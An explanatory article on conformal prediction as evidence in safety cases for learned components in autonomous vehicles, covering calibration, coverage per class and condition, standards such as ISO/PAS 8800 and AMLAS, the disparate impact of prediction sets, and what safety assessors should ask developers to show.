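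In a second experiment, the system had to predict when a robot would fail to pick up an object. With the miss rate limited to 5%, it raised false alarms for 11% of successful attempts. When the researchers replaced the score with random noise, the miss rate stayed within the limit, as expected from the theory, but the false alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%.

Luo and colleagues also discuss who can rely on the guarantee. Most drivers have at most one collision, so they have little reason to care whether failures in different collisions are related. A company with a large fleet has more reason to worry because many of its vehicles could fail in the same situation. The company also risks an unlucky calibration set if all its vehicles share one threshold.

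Luo and colleagues reply that failures were not highly correlated in their driving data, and they cite the low variance of the miss rate over 100 random splits. With a 6% limit, the variance was 0.0014, which gives a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, more than half the limit. They also picked only one vehicle path from each scene to make the data exchangeable. That was right for calibration, but it removed the related cases in which correlated failures would show up.

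Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) survey similar methods in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction: Practical Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems*. They value conformal prediction because it works with complex learned components, has formal guarantees and is easy to understand. Traditional verification tries to check every behaviour of a system, which is rarely feasible for a large neural network, whereas statistical verification checks all but a small share of behaviours. Zouzou and colleagues, who calibrated margins around runways, see their results as a step towards certification in aviation.

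Bloomfield and colleagues are more reserved. They accept that a vehicle could plan a path with the chosen confidence if nothing in the prediction set conflicts with that path. But they stress that this confidence applies to the algorithm over many inputs and may be higher or lower for any single prediction. The algorithm can also return an empty set or a set of all classes, which may be of little use to the rest of the system.

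Guarantees for classes and groups partly address the first concern because they average over fewer, more similar cases. For safety, the planner can address the second concern by treating an empty set as if it contained every class. This never reduces coverage, since an empty set always leaves out the true class, but the vehicle has to slow down or stop each time.

Their third concern is that the guarantee assumes new inputs come from the same distribution as earlier data. In the original form of conformal prediction, new cases can join the comparison data, so several similar but unfamiliar inputs can make one another look normal. A fixed calibration set avoids this problem but still depends on the same assumption. Bloomfield and colleagues also want the calibration set to have the same distribution as the training set, but the proof doesn't require this. The calibration data have to resemble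 the inputs seen in the field, and if the training data don't resemble those inputs, matching the calibration data to the training data will give the wrong threshold.

Both sides accept the theorem but disagree about how much of a safety argument it can support. The chain of claims about wheelchair users supports the more cautious view, because conformal prediction can support the fifth claim well, but the four claims above it need other kinds of evidence.

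### What standards and guidance ask for

ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, summarises many of its requirements for BSI, the British standards body, and applies them to a traffic sign detector. Developers have to justify their safety requirements, trace data requirements back to them, and set a pass mark for every test. If the system meets a requirement in only some of its operating conditions, they have to tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle. None of the requirements that Hawkins lists mentions conformal prediction, coverage for each class or a statistical confidence level.

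However, they allow such evidence. Developers have to report where the detector falls short, and a miss limit for each kind of weather would show this. The example also starts with a requirement for a single class, that the detector find stop signs in the correct place in 95% of frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.

Hawkins derives this figure from a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, the number of signs on the route and the number of frames the vehicle needs to respond safely. But an average over frames doesn't show how the misses are distributed among the signs. At 50 km/h and 30 frames per second, a vehicle records about 173 frames over 80 metres. One detector could find every sign in about 164 of those frames, while another could find 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and miss the last one completely. Both detectors meet the requirement, but a vehicle using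 the second drives through one stop sign in 20.

The next step replaces the requirement with a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. Like the average precision in the runway study, this score summarizes performance over many confidence thresholds. A detector that finds 90% of the signs with no false detections and never finds the rest can score 0.90 and still miss the 95% requirement at every threshold. Hawkins does ask developers to justify that the chosen score satisfies the original requirements. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a safety case concerns a classifier with one threshold, so its error rates at that threshold are more relevant than an average over all of them. A conformal claim meets this demand because it applies to the threshold in use.

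False detections have a similar problem with units. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example and requires the probability of a false stop sign to be below 1% per frame. At 30 frames per second, this would allow up to 1,080 false detections per hour. A limit on false detections per hour of driving, counted after the system has combined several frames, would be easier to compare with the danger of sudden braking.

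Paterson and colleagues present AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for learned components in six stages, from defining the component's role to deploying it. AMLAS requires performance limits that represent safe operation, and they say a single number is rarely enough to represent it. AMLAS also requires robustness, meaning good performance under all the conditions experts expect. For traffic signs, these conditions cover rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs, each with three or four levels.

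Hawkins's version requires data on every viable combination of these levels. There are up to 1,728 combinations, so claiming 99% coverage with 95% confidence for each one separately would take up to 516,672 independent encounters per type of sign. The dataset in the example has about 52,000 images of 43 types, or fewer than one image per combination and type. A more realistic plan would treat the 21 individual levels as overlapping groups. Each group would still need enough encounters, but one encounter in heavy rain at night would count towards both "heavy rain" and "dark".

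The dataset in the example has few warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife, so the developers merge them into one class. The merged class has more calibration data than each sign would have alone, but any guarantee for it holds only on average across the different signs. That is reasonable if a vehicle should respond to a deer sign and a toad sign in the same way. If not, the developers need to check them separately.

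The verification data in the example include extra images of extreme conditions, some of them synthetic. These images help find weaknesses, but because they were deliberately selected, they can't directly support a confidence statement about field coverage.

### When a person acts on the set

In many systems, a person rather than a planner uses the prediction set. A doctor may receive a list of possible diagnoses, or a remote operator a list of possible objects. The safety case then needs evidence about how people use these lists.

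In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Jesse Cresswell and colleagues (2024) gave participants prediction sets as an aid and compared the quality of their decisions across groups. The disparity between groups was larger when the sets had equal coverage for each group than when they came from ordinary marginal calibration. The researchers recommend making set sizes more equal across groups instead, which led to less disparity in their experiments.

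A likely reason is that equal coverage requires larger prediction sets for groups whose outcomes are harder to predict. A list of two diagnoses helps a doctor more than a list of six, so patients in these groups benefit less even though their lists contain the right answer just as often.

This is a serious objection to using equal coverage as proof of fairness, but a weaker one to requiring a minimum coverage level in a safety case. If melanoma is missing from a prediction set, a doctor may not consider it, and shrinking the sets for one group could make such omissions more common. Developers need to measure both coverage and the decisions people make with the sets, separately for each group, even when coverage or set sizes are equal across groups.

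### What an assessor should ask to see

- **Counts for each group.** The developer should report the number of independent encounters for each class and named group, not just the number of frames. The report should also list the encounters that the team excluded and the reasons.
- **A complete confidence statement.** It should name the group, the operating conditions, the software version, the coverage and the confidence level. It should also make clear whether the confidence applies to one group or to all of them together.
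- **Set sizes.** An average can hide the cases that matter, so the assessor needs the distribution for each class and condition. This includes the share of sets with no labels or with every label, along with the planner's response to each.
- **False alarms.** The most useful figure is the number of unnecessary reactions per hour of driving, after any later stage has filtered the detections.
- **Monitoring for shift.** The developer should explain how it finds missed people in the field and how quickly it would notice a change. In the earlier test, six or more misses in 299 new encounters would trigger an investigation. This rule would almost certainly detect a fall in coverage to 95%, but it would detect a fall to 98% only a little over half the time. If reviewers label five encounters a day, collecting 299 takes two months.
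- **Rules for recalibration.** These should state which changes require a new threshold and where the fresh data will come from. If a team recalibrates every month with 299 new encounters, the chance that at least one of the year's 12 thresholds has coverage below 99% is about 46%. To be 95% confident in all 12, it needs 546 encounters each time. The rules should also state what the vehicle does after a drop in coverage and before the next valid threshold, for example whether it stops driving in the affected conditions.
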